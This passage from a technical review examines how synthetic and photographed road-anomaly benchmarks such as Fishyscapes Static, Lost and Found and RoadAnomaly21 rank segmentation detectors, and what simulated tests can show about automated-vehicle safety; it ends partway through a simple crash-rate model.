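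Scores on Static were already near the maximum in December 2020, when the Fishyscapes results included a method with an AP of 96.8 on the hidden images. By July 2026 the top score had risen by about one point, if the hidden and public images are comparable.

The methods still differ clearly in relative FPR95. On a Cityscapes image of about two million pixels, Mask2Anomaly would wrongly flag around 17,000 pixels, UNO 6,000 and LARAD 800. But these differences do not hold on the photographs. LARAD has by far the lowest FPR95 of the four on Static, yet on Lost and Found it flags 11.6% of the normal pixels, more than four times as many as UNO. The correlation between the two sets is therefore only 0.4 for FPR95, although both rank the methods identically by AP. *LARAD* attributes its weaker results on Lost and Found to the very small, isolated obstacles there, which are harder to detect for a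 method that relies on scene layout.

Some of the remaining errors on Static may not be worth fixing, because pixels on the softened borders of the pasted objects are labeled either fully anomalous or fully normal. A detector that gained its last two points of AP by tracing these borders more exactly would be no better at finding unknown objects.

Static can still separate weaker detectors. In Yan and Elger's comparison, detectors without outlier exposure span more than 50 AP points, and their order on Static is a reasonable guide to their order on Lost and Found. Static is therefore useful for quickly checking a new anomaly score that needs no training. Some researchers no longer use it to compare the leading detectors. The driving benchmarks in *SAFe*, from September 2026, include Lost and Found photographs and the test sets of Chan and colleagues, but not Static.

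Lost and Found may soon reach the same point. *LARAD* lists an AP of 93.6 and an FPR95 of 0.5 on Lost and Found for PixOOD, another recent detector, but gives no result for PixOOD on Static. PixOOD's AP on RoadAnomaly21 is only 68.9, far below LARAD's 96.6, so a detector that scores almost perfectly on one set of photographs may not do so on another.

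## What differs between the test sets besides realism

Fishyscapes Static and Lost and Found differ in more than whether their images are synthetic or photographed, and two photographed sets can also rank detectors differently. So if a detector ranks first on Static and fifth on Lost and Found, the pasted anomalies are not necessarily the cause.

### Prevalence

A detector that catches 50% of anomalous pixels and flags 1% of normal ones on every test set still has lower precision where anomalous pixels are rarer. In Static, about 2.5% of the evaluated pixels are anomalous. Out of a million pixels, the detector catches 12,500 of the 25,000 anomalous ones and wrongly flags 9,750 normal ones, so its precision is 56%. In Lost and Found, where 0.3% are anomalous, it catches 1,500 of the 3,000 anomalous pixels in a million and wrongly flags 9,970 normal ones, so its precision is 13%.

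In general, for prevalence π, recall *r* and a share *f* of normal pixels flagged,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The same detector would have the following precision on other sets:

| Test set | Type of anomaly | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographed | 14.4% | 89% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 2.5% | 56% |
| StreetHazards | Rendered | 1.0% | 34% |
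| BDD-Anomaly | Photographed | 1.0% | 34% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Photographed | 0.3% | 13% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Photographed | 0.3% | 13% |

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) gives the pixel shares for StreetHazards, and Chan and colleagues give those for RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and BDD-Anomaly. The photographed sets have both the highest and the lowest shares, with the synthetic sets in between, so a low AP on Lost and Found is not evidence that photographs are harder than pasted images.

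Prevalence can also change which detector scores higher. For example, detector A might rank half of the anomalous pixels above every normal pixel, but rank 20% of the normal pixels above the other half. Detector B might rank 0.5% of the normal pixels above all the anomalous ones. At a prevalence of 2.5%, A has an AP of 54 and B has 65. At 0.3%, A has 51 and B only 22, because B's false alarms now outnumber the anomalous pixels.

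FPR95 does not depend on prevalence, so it is 20% for A and 0.5% for B in both cases. Static and Lost and Found agree less on the ranking of the 2019 methods by FPR95 (0.52) than by AP (0.65). If prevalence were the main reason for the different rankings, the two sets should agree better by FPR95. Prevalence therefore probably explains little of the change in order, though it probably explains much of the fall in AP.

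Researchers could remove this difference by counting each normal pixel in Lost and Found as 0.12 of a pixel. Anomalous pixels would then be as prevalent there as in Static, and the detector in the first example would have a precision of 56% on both test sets.

### Object size and position

The average object in the public Lost and Found images covers 0.13% of the picture, about the area of a square 52 pixels on a side. The anomalous area in an average Static image is about 16 times as large. In RoadAnomaly21, the average object covers 4.1% of the picture. Chan and colleagues found that detectors often fail to flag even one pixel of a small object.

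Object size affects some detectors much more than others. Laskar and colleagues collected photographs of unknown objects on Indian roads, such as tyres, water tanks and piles of sand, and divided the objects into four size groups, ranging from those up to about 16 × 16 pixels to those above about 112 × 112. The table gives the F1 score for five of the nine detectors they tested this way. F1 combines precision and recall, here counted over objects instead of pixels, and higher is better.

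| Detector | Smallest | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 28.5 | 51.1 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| PixOOD | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
| JSR-Net | 21.3 | 27.9 | 35.9 | 5.0 |
| EAM, with outlier exposure | 17.2 | 39.7 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| RbA, with outlier exposure | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |

The ranking of detectors also depends on object size. Across nine detectors, the rank correlation between scores on the smallest and largest objects is 0.0, even though every picture is a photograph. This coefficient and the others in this section are new calculations from published scores. RbA has the best score of the nine on the largest objects and the second worst on the smallest. UNO, EAM and RbA build on a network that predicts whole regions, which helps them with large objects. PixOOD and JSR-Net score each pixel separately and often fail to cover the whole of a large object. Static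 has mostly large objects and Lost and Found mostly small ones, so the ranking would probably change somewhat between them even if both sets were photographs.

The position of the objects also differs. In Lost and Found, they are mostly near the centre of the image, so giving higher scores to the road ahead, whatever is on it, would improve a detector's results there but worsen them on Static.

### Streets, cameras and the scored area

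Static pastes objects into Cityscapes scenes, so its backgrounds resemble the training images of a detector trained on Cityscapes. The car parks and industrial streets in Lost and Found differ more from those images, and RoadAnomaly21 shows roads in many countries. On these two test sets, a detector must find the object without flagging the street just because it differs from the training images.

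Blum and colleagues attributed the lower scores on Lost and Found to its many small objects and its different scenes, neither of which has to do with pasting. They noticed that the void classifier raised many false alarms where the street looked unlike Cityscapes, and that the segmentation network mislabelled the same places.

The photographs from India allow a more direct test, because Laskar and colleagues also provide 3,436 training images from Indian roads. They trained detectors on either these or Cityscapes, then tested both versions on the same 980 photographs. They scored each detector once on the whole image and once on only the road and the anomalies. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* has the full results for training on Cityscapes. The AP scores were:

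| Detector | Outlier exposure | Whole image, trained on Cityscapes | Road only, trained on Cityscapes | Whole image, trained on India | Road only, trained on India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 56.4 | 76.1 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
| UNO | Yes | 55.5 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 94.0 |
| EAM | Yes | 54.5 | 61.4 | 76.8 | 95.6 |
| EAM | No | 51.5 | 58.0 | 77.1 | 94.5 |
| PEBAL | Yes | 48.3 | 73.6 | 64.5 | 92.5 |
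| RbA | No | 43.3 | 62.4 | 75.7 | 92.7 |
| PEBAL | No | 38.8 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 92.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 37.5 | 63.3 | 32.0 | 48.9 |
| PixOOD | No | 11.4 | 92.3 | 20.3 | 93.1 |
| DaCUP | No | 5.2 | 86.0 | 5.4 | 85.5 |
| JSR-Net | No | 3.6 | 80.7 | 4.2 | 85.7 |

The whole-image and road-only rankings have a correlation of −0.48 for detectors trained on Cityscapes and 0.82 for detectors trained on Indian roads. Among the Cityscapes-trained detectors, PixOOD, DaCUP and JSR-Net take the last three places on the whole image and the first three on the road. They flag many scattered pixels in buildings and traffic, which road-only scoring ignores.

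The choice of training streets matters just as much when only the road is scored. On the same test photographs, the road-only rankings after training on Cityscapes and after training on India have a correlation of −0.30. Most of the region-based detectors gain 20 points or more from training on Indian roads, while the three pixel-based ones gain at most 5. On the whole image, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, but the false-alarm rates differ. RbA with outlier exposure has an FPR95 of 81% after training on Cityscapes and 4% after training on India.

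The coefficients are imprecise because these eleven entries include several pairs of the same detector, but they still show that unfamiliar streets and the choice of scored area can change how detectors rank, even when no images are synthetic. Static and RoadObstacle21 differ in both respects, because RoadObstacle21 scores only the road and includes gravel, brick, wet and cracked surfaces.

The kind of road surface can also change which detector scores highest. Chan and colleagues tested road inpainting, which redraws patches of the road and looks for differences from the photograph, and maximised entropy, which trains the segmentation network to be uncertain about example objects. On the motorway images in RoadObstacle21, road inpainting had an AP of 83 and maximised entropy had 64. On cracked roads surrounded by snow, road inpainting had only 21 and maximised entropy had 77.

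Light can matter even more for false alarms. RbA, trained on Indian roads without outlier exposure, had an FPR95 of 6% on daytime photographs and 97% on photographs taken in poor light, fog or rain. The two groups also contain different objects, so light may not explain the whole difference. Laskar and colleagues argue that the standard benchmarks cannot separate the effects of unfamiliar streets, lighting and object size.

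### Kinds of unknown object

StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly have the same prevalence, so prevalence cannot explain why some methods rank differently on them. The anomalies are of different kinds, foreign objects in StreetHazards and ordinary traffic in BDD-Anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 10,229 bicycles, 4,296 motorcycles and only 180 trains in BDD100K, the source of BDD-Anomaly's photographs, so most of the anomalies in BDD-Anomaly are probably two-wheelers.

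The confidence branch might have ranked higher on BDD-Anomaly than on StreetHazards because of how closely the anomalies resemble objects the network knows, rather than because of the rendering. A bicycle in BDD-Anomaly is similar to known objects in its surroundings, its size and often in having a rider, while a whale on a street in StreetHazards has almost nothing in common with them. The published scores are not enough to separate the two explanations.

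Chan and colleagues chose not to test their methods on BDD-Anomaly because its three classes also appear in Cityscapes and are therefore known classes for most segmentation models. They also found known objects mislabelled as trains or bicycles.

Results on RoadAnomaly21 suggest that object type matters less than size or scene, at least for photographs from a single set. The set contains 59 images with only animals and 23 with only unknown vehicles, such as jet skis, rickshaws and carriages. The AP rankings of ten methods on these two groups have a correlation of 0.86. The largest changes are for dropout, which rises from eighth on animals to fifth on vehicles, and embedding density, which falls from fourth to seventh.

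### How well photographed sets agree with each other

A correlation of 0.65 between a pasted and a photographed test set would be low if photographed sets agreed almost perfectly with each other, but not if they reached only 0.6. Chan and colleagues ran the same ten methods on four photographed test sets, so their results provide this baseline. One of the four is the original Lost and Found test set, from which they removed images with children or bicycles as obstacles. Their version covers only the road, whereas the Fishyscapes version covers the whole scene.

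| Pair of photographed sets | Correlation by AP | Correlation by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| RoadAnomaly21 and original Lost and Found | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| RoadObstacle21 and original Lost and Found | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Fishyscapes and original Lost and Found | 0.62 | 0.42 |

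On average, the photographed sets agree with each other about as well as Static agreed with Lost and Found in 2019. Even for the two versions of Lost and Found, whose photographs come from the same project, agreement by AP is only 0.62.

However, the methods differ from those in the 2019 comparison, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable. The later list has only one version of embedding density, adds newer methods and uses several segmentation networks instead of one. With ten methods, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 is roughly −0.05 to 0.9. Given the baseline, a correlation of around 0.6 is not by itself evidence against pasted images, but the baseline does not prove that they are as good as photographs.

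Maximised entropy and SynBoost, an extension of image resynthesis, take the first two places by AP on all four photographed sets, and this agreement on the best methods may matter more to an engineer. By contrast, the top five methods on Lost and Found in 2019 appeared in reverse order on Static. But maximised entropy and SynBoost were well ahead of most of the other methods, whereas the 2019 list had no such clear leaders across its test sets.

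Much of the disagreement between photographed sets comes from a few methods. Embedding density ranks third on the original Lost and Found, with an AP of 61.7, and last on RoadObstacle21, with 0.8. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to unfamiliar road surfaces. Embedding density was also the method most sensitive to blending, so the pasting, the unfamiliar streets or both could explain its fall from first on Static to fifth on Lost and Found.

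A change of camera can have a similar effect. Laskar and colleagues labelled 1,140 frames from cheap dashboard cameras on Indian roads, in addition to their still photographs. For the eleven detectors trained on Indian roads, the whole-image rankings on the two sets correlate at 0.96 by AP but only 0.46 by FPR95. UNO's FPR95 rises from 3% on the still photographs to 90% on the dashboard videos. The two sets also differ in their objects and scenes, but both contain only real images.

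### An experiment that would isolate realism

To measure the effect of synthetic images alone, researchers would need the same object in the same place, seen by the same camera, in both photographed and synthetic form. They could close a street to traffic, fix a camera in place, and photograph the street with and without each object. They would then create several versions of each scene:

| Version | What it would test |
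|---|---|
| A second photograph of the object, taken shortly afterwards | How much scores vary between two real pictures |
| The object cut out and pasted back into the photograph of the empty street | The border and blending |
| The same object cut from a photograph taken elsewhere and pasted in | Differences in light, perspective and camera noise as well |
| A similar object painted into the same region by a generative model | Generated pixels |
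| The object and street rebuilt and rendered in a simulator | The look of the whole rendered scene |

Prevalence, size, position and street would then be nearly the same in every version. If the detectors ranked the same on the two real photographs but differently on the pasted ones, the pasting would be the likely cause. The inpainted version would be the hardest to match, because a generator prompted for a sofa produces a different sofa. The researchers would also need known objects in every version as a control.

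An easier experiment would need no new photographs or labels. Researchers could take each obstacle in the existing Lost and Found photographs, apply the border softening, blur and colour changes from Fishyscapes, and leave it in place. Any change in the ranking of methods would then come from the processing. This experiment would not test the effects of mismatched lighting or a different camera.

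No published experiment in road anomaly segmentation seems to compare photographs of scenes with synthetic versions of the same scenes. Tian and colleagues came closest by redrawing the same simulated scenes in three styles, but they had no photographs of those scenes.

### Paired experiments in related tasks

Researchers have run paired experiments on detecting ordinary road users. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used recordings from two South Korean districts whose streets have a detailed copy in a simulator, called a digital twin. They placed each recorded vehicle in the twin, replaced it with the most similar 3D model from a library, and rendered the scene from the original camera position. A diffusion model then redrew the renderings to look like photographs.

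They trained three detectors on real images and ran them on all three versions of about 6,000 other frames. The table gives AP averaged over cars, buses and trucks, here for finding 3D boxes around vehicles instead of anomalous pixels:

| Detector | Recorded | Rendered | Rendered and redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |

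The three detectors' AP was about half as high on the renderings as on the recordings. PETR ranked first on the recordings, 7.0 points ahead of second-placed DETR3D, but its lead shrank to 0.3 on the renderings. On the redrawn images DETR3D was ahead by 1.5, even though these images were much closer to the recordings by a standard measure of image similarity and all three detectors scored higher on them than on the plain renderings.

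This is weak evidence about rankings because there are only three detectors and the gaps between them are small. The scores also depend on both appearance and geometry. The corners of the simulated vehicles were on average 0.57 metres from their recorded positions, and Lim and colleagues scored the predictions against the original boxes, so a detector could locate a simulated car correctly and still lose points. The plain and redrawn versions share the same layout, so the difference between their scores better shows the effect of appearance.

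*LiDARsim* (2020) describes a paired test for lidar and a measure that would also suit anomaly detection. A detector trained on real scans processes both a real scan and its simulated copy. Detection agreement is the share of labelled objects with the same outcome in both:

agreement = (objects found in both + objects missed in both) / all objects

Agreement, the fraction of objects that a detector either finds in both test sets or misses in both, can reveal differences that an average score hides. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects in the real scans and 80 in the simulated ones, its recall is the same. But if the 20 objects it misses in the real scans are all different from the 20 it misses in the simulated ones, it finds only 60 in both and misses none in both, so the agreement is 0.6. For road anomalies, researchers could calculate the agreement between results on photographed and pasted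 versions of the same objects at a fixed threshold.

Even a detailed digital twin can differ from the real site in ways that have little to do with how realistic it looks. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines lidar detectors trained on digital twins and used at real roadsides. Four differences determined the score. The twins had no walking pedestrians, and their scans had about 220,000 points, while the real test scans had been cropped to 50,000. The simulated objects were smaller and sparser, with tighter boxes than human annotators draw, and one twin was misaligned with the real sensor. Correcting such differences improved results on real validation scans, and typically a quarter to three quarters of the gain carried over to the test scans. But adjustments fitted to the few objects in a validation set made the test results worse.

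## Detectors trained on pasted objects and tested on pasted objects

Most of the detectors with the highest scores on Fishyscapes Static were trained on images with pasted objects, made much like the test images. Part of their high scores may therefore come from this similarity, which would not help on a real road.

### How outlier exposure by pasting works

Bevandić and colleagues took their training objects from ImageNet, a general photograph collection. They cut out the first annotated bounding box from each of the 544,546 images that had them. During training, they shrank a box to about 5% of the size of the street image and pasted it at a random position. The pasted rectangle still contains some of the object's original background. A few boxes show objects from known classes, such as taxis, but correctly labelled examples of those classes far outnumber them.

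The network has two outputs, called heads, which share the same features. One head assigns pixels to the known classes and learns only from normal pixels. The other estimates the probability *p* that a pixel is an outlier, meaning that it belongs to a pasted patch. Its training loss for each pixel is

loss = −log *p* for a pasted pixel, and −log(1 − *p*) for a normal one

At test time, *p* is the anomaly score.

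An earlier version of the network was trained on whole street images and whole ImageNet images, without pasting. It could tell street images from photographs of other scenes almost perfectly, with an AP of 98.9. But on WD-Pascal, where animals are pasted into street scenes, its AP was only 3.5, lower than the 5.0 of softmax confidence without any outlier exposure. Training with pasted patches raised the AP on WD-Pascal to 34.9. Bevandić and colleagues concluded that the outlier head must be trained on mixed images. But WD-Pascal is also made by pasting, so the head may have learned to detect patches from another photograph as well as unknown objects.

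Three versions of the detector had the following results on the hidden Fishyscapes images:

| Version | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of one size | 82.9 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 76.9 |
| Patches of many sizes | 86.2 | 21.2 | 2.4 | 36.9 |
| Many sizes, combined with softmax confidence | 84.0 | 30.9 | 10.3 | 22.2 |

All three beat embedding density, the previous leader on Static, by more than 20 AP points on that dataset, but none reached the Dirichlet network's 34.3 AP on Lost and Found. Prevalence cannot explain the whole difference, because FPR95 was also much worse on Lost and Found.

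### Later detectors and COCO objects

Later detectors use the outlines of objects instead of boxes. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, introduced PEBAL, which learns from COCO objects cut out along their outlines and pasted into Cityscapes photographs. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, the paper that introduced RPL, write the operation as

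training image = (1 − *m*) × street + *m* × COCO photograph

where *m* is 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else. This is the alpha blending formula without the soft border, so every object has a hard edge.

Mask2Anomaly, from *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation* (2023), also learns from pasted COCO objects, using their masks to widen the gap between its scores for known and unknown regions. *DenseHybrid* (2022) pastes objects from ADE20K, another collection of labelled photographs. Tian and colleagues point out that maximised entropy, also called Meta-OoD, learns from whole COCO images without pasting anything.

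Xia and colleagues list the official AP scores of these detectors on the hidden test images:

| Detector | Examples of unknown objects in training | Static | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | Pasted COCO objects and whole COCO images | 96.0 | 55.4 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Pasted COCO objects | 95.2 | 46.0 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| PEBAL | Pasted COCO objects | 92.4 | 44.2 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
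| Maximised entropy | Whole COCO images | 86.6 | 30.0 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| DenseHybrid | Pasted ADE20K objects | 72.3 | 43.9 | 42.1 | 80.8 |

Every detector's AP is at least 28 points higher on Static than on Lost and Found.

Xia and colleagues also list scores on the public images, which show that Mask2Anomaly's two AP scores on Lost and Found differ because they were measured on different images, 69.4 on the public ones and 46.0 on the hidden ones. Yan and Elger's comparison paired its public score on Lost and Found with its hidden score on Static. Using the public score for both datasets would lower the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.76.

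### Why the scores are higher on Static

Besides prevalence and unfamiliar streets, three differences could explain the gap. The detectors may have learned cues that give away pasted objects, the training objects may belong to the same categories as the pasted test objects, and the photographed objects are smaller.

#### Giveaway cues

If detectors learn to recognise hard edges or pixels from another camera, they should find pasted objects and overlook photographed ones, and a detector trained without pasting should have a smaller gap. Maximised entropy has the largest gap in the table, 57 points, although its training images contain no pasted borders. A detector can therefore have a large gap without learning to spot such borders. But maximised entropy could still have learned the general look of COCO photographs, which may resemble the Pascal photographs used for Static.

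De Jorge and colleagues replaced the pasted COCO objects in detectors' training data with objects from COCO categories inpainted into Cityscapes images. AP on Static rose from 89.6 to 95.1 for RPL and from 72.2 to 77.6 for RbA, while Mask2Anomaly's FPR95 stayed almost the same. This is evidence against the simple explanation that detectors do well on Static because they saw the same pasting in training. Detectors could still be relying on editing cues, since inpainted objects also have softened borders and pixels that did not come from the street camera.

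A more direct test would be to add pasted cars and people to Static, as the Fishyscapes team did for Fishyscapes Web.

#### Shared categories

COCO's 80 categories include all 12 that Static uses, such as cows, sofas and bottles. Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023), in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*, warn that such similarities can make results look too good. If these similarities explain the gap, removing most COCO categories from training should hurt a detector much more on Static than on Lost and Found.

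Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL on random selections of categories and averaged the results of six runs. The AP on the public images was as follows:

| Training for PEBAL | Static | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|
| No outlier exposure, energy score only | 41.7 | 16.1 |
| One COCO category | 85.8 | 53.6 |
| About 10% of the categories | 91.4 | 55.1 |
| Full training | 92.1 | 58.8 |

The energy score, which PEBAL also uses, combines all the logits of a pixel into one number. Training with a single category, such as clocks or laptops, produced about 88% of the total gain on both sets, so shared categories seem to explain little of the gap. However, some of the random selections may have included a category from Static. A better test would deliberately leave out the 12 categories from Static. Tian and colleagues say that they excluded COCO images containing objects from the test sets, but they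 also describe training on all 80 categories, so the amount of overlap is unclear.

Another way to avoid shared categories is to generate the training examples. Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, trained a generative model alongside the detector to produce examples just outside the range of normal street images. Delić and colleagues compared patches from a similar model with pasted ADE20K objects as training examples, using StreetHazards. With the same network and anomaly score, AP was 12.1 for the generated patches and 24.6 for the real objects.

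The real objects' similarity to the test objects may have contributed to this difference, but the generated examples were also square patches that lacked the shapes of real objects. Both kinds were pasted into the training images, so a detector evidently learns less from a pasted border alone than from a pasted real object.

#### Object size

Results from Bevandić and colleagues suggest that object size affects detection. Their detector had a higher AP on large photographed objects in Lost and Found than on small ones, and training it on small pasted objects improved its results on that dataset. Softmax confidence did better on smaller objects, because it mainly responds to an object's edges and misses the interior of large objects. Combining the two scores therefore helped on Lost and Found.

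They also varied the size of the pasted patches from 0.1% to 10% of the street image instead of always using 5%. On the public Lost and Found images, AP rose from 25.4 to 36.9 and FPR95 fell from 90 to 20. On the hidden images, AP rose by 5.5 points on Lost and Found and by 3.3 on Static.

Size therefore explains part of the gap, but 65 points remained after this change. Training on small patches cannot fully solve the problem for this network, because its output has only a quarter of the input's resolution and very small objects nearly disappear.

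### Gains on photographed anomalies

Outlier exposure also improves results on photographs, which contain no traces of pasting. Softmax confidence has an AP of 28.0 on RoadAnomaly21 and 15.7 on RoadObstacle21, while maximised entropy has about 85 on both. Maximised entropy does not use pasting, so its success is evidence for outlier exposure in general. Mask2Anomaly and RPL train with pasted objects and have APs between 83 and 94 on the two sets, so this kind of training can also work.

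These detectors use different networks, so de Jorge and colleagues' results before and after training on pasted COCO objects are a fairer comparison:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21, before | RoadAnomaly21, after | RoadObstacle21, before | RoadObstacle21, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 53.0 | 78.3 | 45.2 | 94.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 93.0 | 94.7 | 73.6 | 94.8 |
| RbA | 86.9 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 98.2 |

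All three improved on both sets, so they must have learned something about unknown objects as well as any traces of pasting. The gains were small where a detector already did well.

Training on pasted objects can also help a detector find rendered anomalies. On StreetHazards, the detector of Bevandić and colleagues had an AP of 18.6, compared with 7.3 for softmax confidence. But its FPR95 was 79, compared with 38, so it found many anomalies more reliably while giving others very low scores. PEBAL's AP of 5.0 on RoadObstacle21 is a more serious exception. Liu and colleagues argue that detectors like PEBAL make errors when the setting changes from city to country because they score each pixel separately and do not learn how an unknown object relates to its surroundings.

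### More natural training objects

If giveaway cues in the training images mislead detectors, training with more natural objects should improve results on photographs. Four projects tried this and improved results mainly on Lost and Found.

#### Matching the style of the street camera

Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues argued in *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) that the difference in style between COCO and Cityscapes gives a network a shortcut. They used a generative model trained on Cityscapes to redraw COCO objects in the style of a street photograph, then pasted them as usual. Redrawing the objects raised AP on the public Lost and Found images by 16 to 21 points across five anomaly scores, compared with pasting them unchanged. With the energy score, AP rose from 52.3 to 69.9.

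This is the best evidence that detectors learn the look of pasted objects and that this lowers their accuracy on photographs. Zhang and colleagues did not report results on Static, so it is unknown whether the same change would lower the score there.

On the photographs in RoadAnomaly, their detector's AP was at best 46.4, barely higher than PEBAL's 45.1, and with two other anomaly scores it was lower. They attribute this to unfamiliar streets, since the segmentation network had been trained only on Cityscapes. The choice of network can matter more than the training objects. When Tian and colleagues changed PEBAL's segmentation network, its AP rose by 17 points on RoadAnomaly and fell by 9 on Static.

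#### Generating and blending new objects

Xia and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate each object in its own picture, such as a dog in the wild. One program cut out the object, and another chose where to place it in a street photograph and adjusted its size and lighting. The object was still pasted in, but it matched the photograph better. The training set combines 25,051 generated objects with 19,449 from COCO.

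They compared this with ordinary pasting for RPL, using 44,500 objects in each case. AP rose from 66.7 to 71.0 on Lost and Found and from 59.4 to 63.9 on their own photographs, which include many taken in bad weather. It stayed at 67.7 on RoadAnomaly. The complete method reached 77.9 on Lost and Found, but most of that gain came from a new anomaly score and training loss.

#### Inpainting the objects or the whole scene

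De Jorge and colleagues inpainted objects into Cityscapes photographs, while *ClimaOoD* used generated streets as well as generated objects. The table shows the change in AP compared with the earlier training data:

| Training data | Detector | Lost and Found | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted COCO categories | RPL | +10.8 | −10.3 | −2.0 |
| Inpainted COCO categories | Mask2Anomaly | +8.5 | −2.6 | +1.2 |
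| Inpainted COCO categories | RbA | +8.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| ClimaOoD | RPL | +5.3 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| ClimaOoD | Mask2Anomaly | +4.7 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| ClimaOoD | RbA | +3.1 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| ClimaOoD | UNO | +5.6 | +1.8 | +4.3 |

Inpainting helped all three detectors on Lost and Found and made all three worse on RoadAnomaly21. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar scenes in RoadAnomaly21 limit the benefit of more realistic objects. That does not fully explain RPL's large drop in AP. When they inpainted 25 other kinds of object, such as wheelie bins and dumped furniture, into the same Cityscapes streets, RPL's AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 78.2, almost the same as with pasted objects. Its FPR95 was still worse, at 27 compared with 18 for pasted objects.

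Training on ClimaOoD produced smaller but more consistent gains. With RoadAnomaly included, AP rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the average gain over all 16 was 2.9 points. *ClimaOoD* attributes the mixed results on RoadObstacle21 to its small objects, which differ from the generated ones.

Some of the gains came from more varied scenes rather than more natural objects. Training RbA on only the clear city scenes from ClimaOoD raised its AP on RoadAnomaly21 from 89.4 to 90.2, and adding the other places and weather raised it to 91.3. RPL followed a similar pattern, so at least half of the improvement on that set came from the added variety. The comparison scores also appear to come from the detectors as originally released, in which case additional training may have contributed too.

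### Training and test images from the same generator

The same problem arises when generated objects replace pasted ones in both training and testing. A detector can learn how a particular generator renders objects, positions them and blends them into a street, and then score higher on a test set made the same way.

De Jorge and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test set can matter. Training RPL on inpainted instead of pasted COCO categories raised its AP by 5.9 points on their inpainted Cityscapes images, 11.3 on the Indian streets and 15.8 on the images with bad weather or darkness, but lowered it by 10.3 on the photographs in RoadAnomaly21. An engineer with only the inpainted test sets would have concluded that the new training data made RPL much better in unfamiliar conditions.

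The inpainted cars and people in these test sets provide some protection, but a detector could still learn what dogs generated by Stable Diffusion look like, and these known objects would not reveal that.

Using the same object names in training and testing had a less consistent effect. The alternative list of 25 objects is identical to the list of anomalies in the test sets. Training RPL on it gave a lower AP than training on the COCO categories for the inpainted Cityscapes images (93.2 against 94.3) and the Indian streets (85.8 against 90.0), but a higher AP for the images with bad weather or darkness (85.7 against 81.2). De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of COCO categories may have compensated for the different names.

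*ClimaOoD* selects its test images from the training collection, so the overlap can extend to the images themselves. If a detector were trained on the full collection, its score on the test set would partly measure how well it had memorized those images.

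## What a result on synthetic anomalies can support in simulation-based validation

Developers of automated vehicles use simulators to test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to arrange on a road, such as a sofa in a motorway lane. Whether a synthetic sofa is realistic enough for the test depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the result.

### Four claims

| Claim | What the simulation must get right |
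|---|---|
| This detector has a failure | At least some simulated failures also happen in reality |
| Detector A is better than detector B | The order of the two detectors |
| This detector misses *x*% of unknown objects on real roads | The miss rate itself, over a realistic mix of objects and scenes |
| The vehicle is safe enough | The miss rate, how often each situation occurs and how the rest of the vehicle reacts |

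Finding failures requires the least realism. Suppose a detector misses 50 synthetic objects, and engineers then test a similar real object for each one on a closed road. If the detector misses 15 of the real objects, the engineers have found 15 real failures, even though 70% of the simulated failures were false leads. The evidence comes from the road tests, and the simulator only helped the engineers choose what to test. Siemens, which sells simulation software, lists finding difficult scenarios for real-world tests among the purposes of virtual testing.

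A simulated test without failures supports much less. If a detector finds the object in each of 10,000 independent simulated scenes, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 0.03%. But this limit applies only to scenes from the simulator. If the detector relied on hard edges or blurry textures to find the objects, its miss rate on real roads could be far higher.

A simulation can support a comparison between two detectors only if it ranks them in the same order as real anomalies would. The scores can be wrong, provided they are wrong by a similar amount for both detectors. Synthetic sets have often preserved the order when one detector was much stronger, but not among the leading detectors.

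A miss rate is harder to establish because it also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose a detector misses 40% of small objects and 5% of large ones. Its miss rate is 12% on a test set where a fifth of the objects are small, and 33% on roads where four fifths are. A simulator that reproduced every individual outcome correctly would still give the wrong rate if it included too many large objects.

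Whether the vehicle is safe enough depends on more than the detector. For crashes with unknown objects, a simple model is

crashes per km = objects met per km × share missed × share of misses that end in a crash

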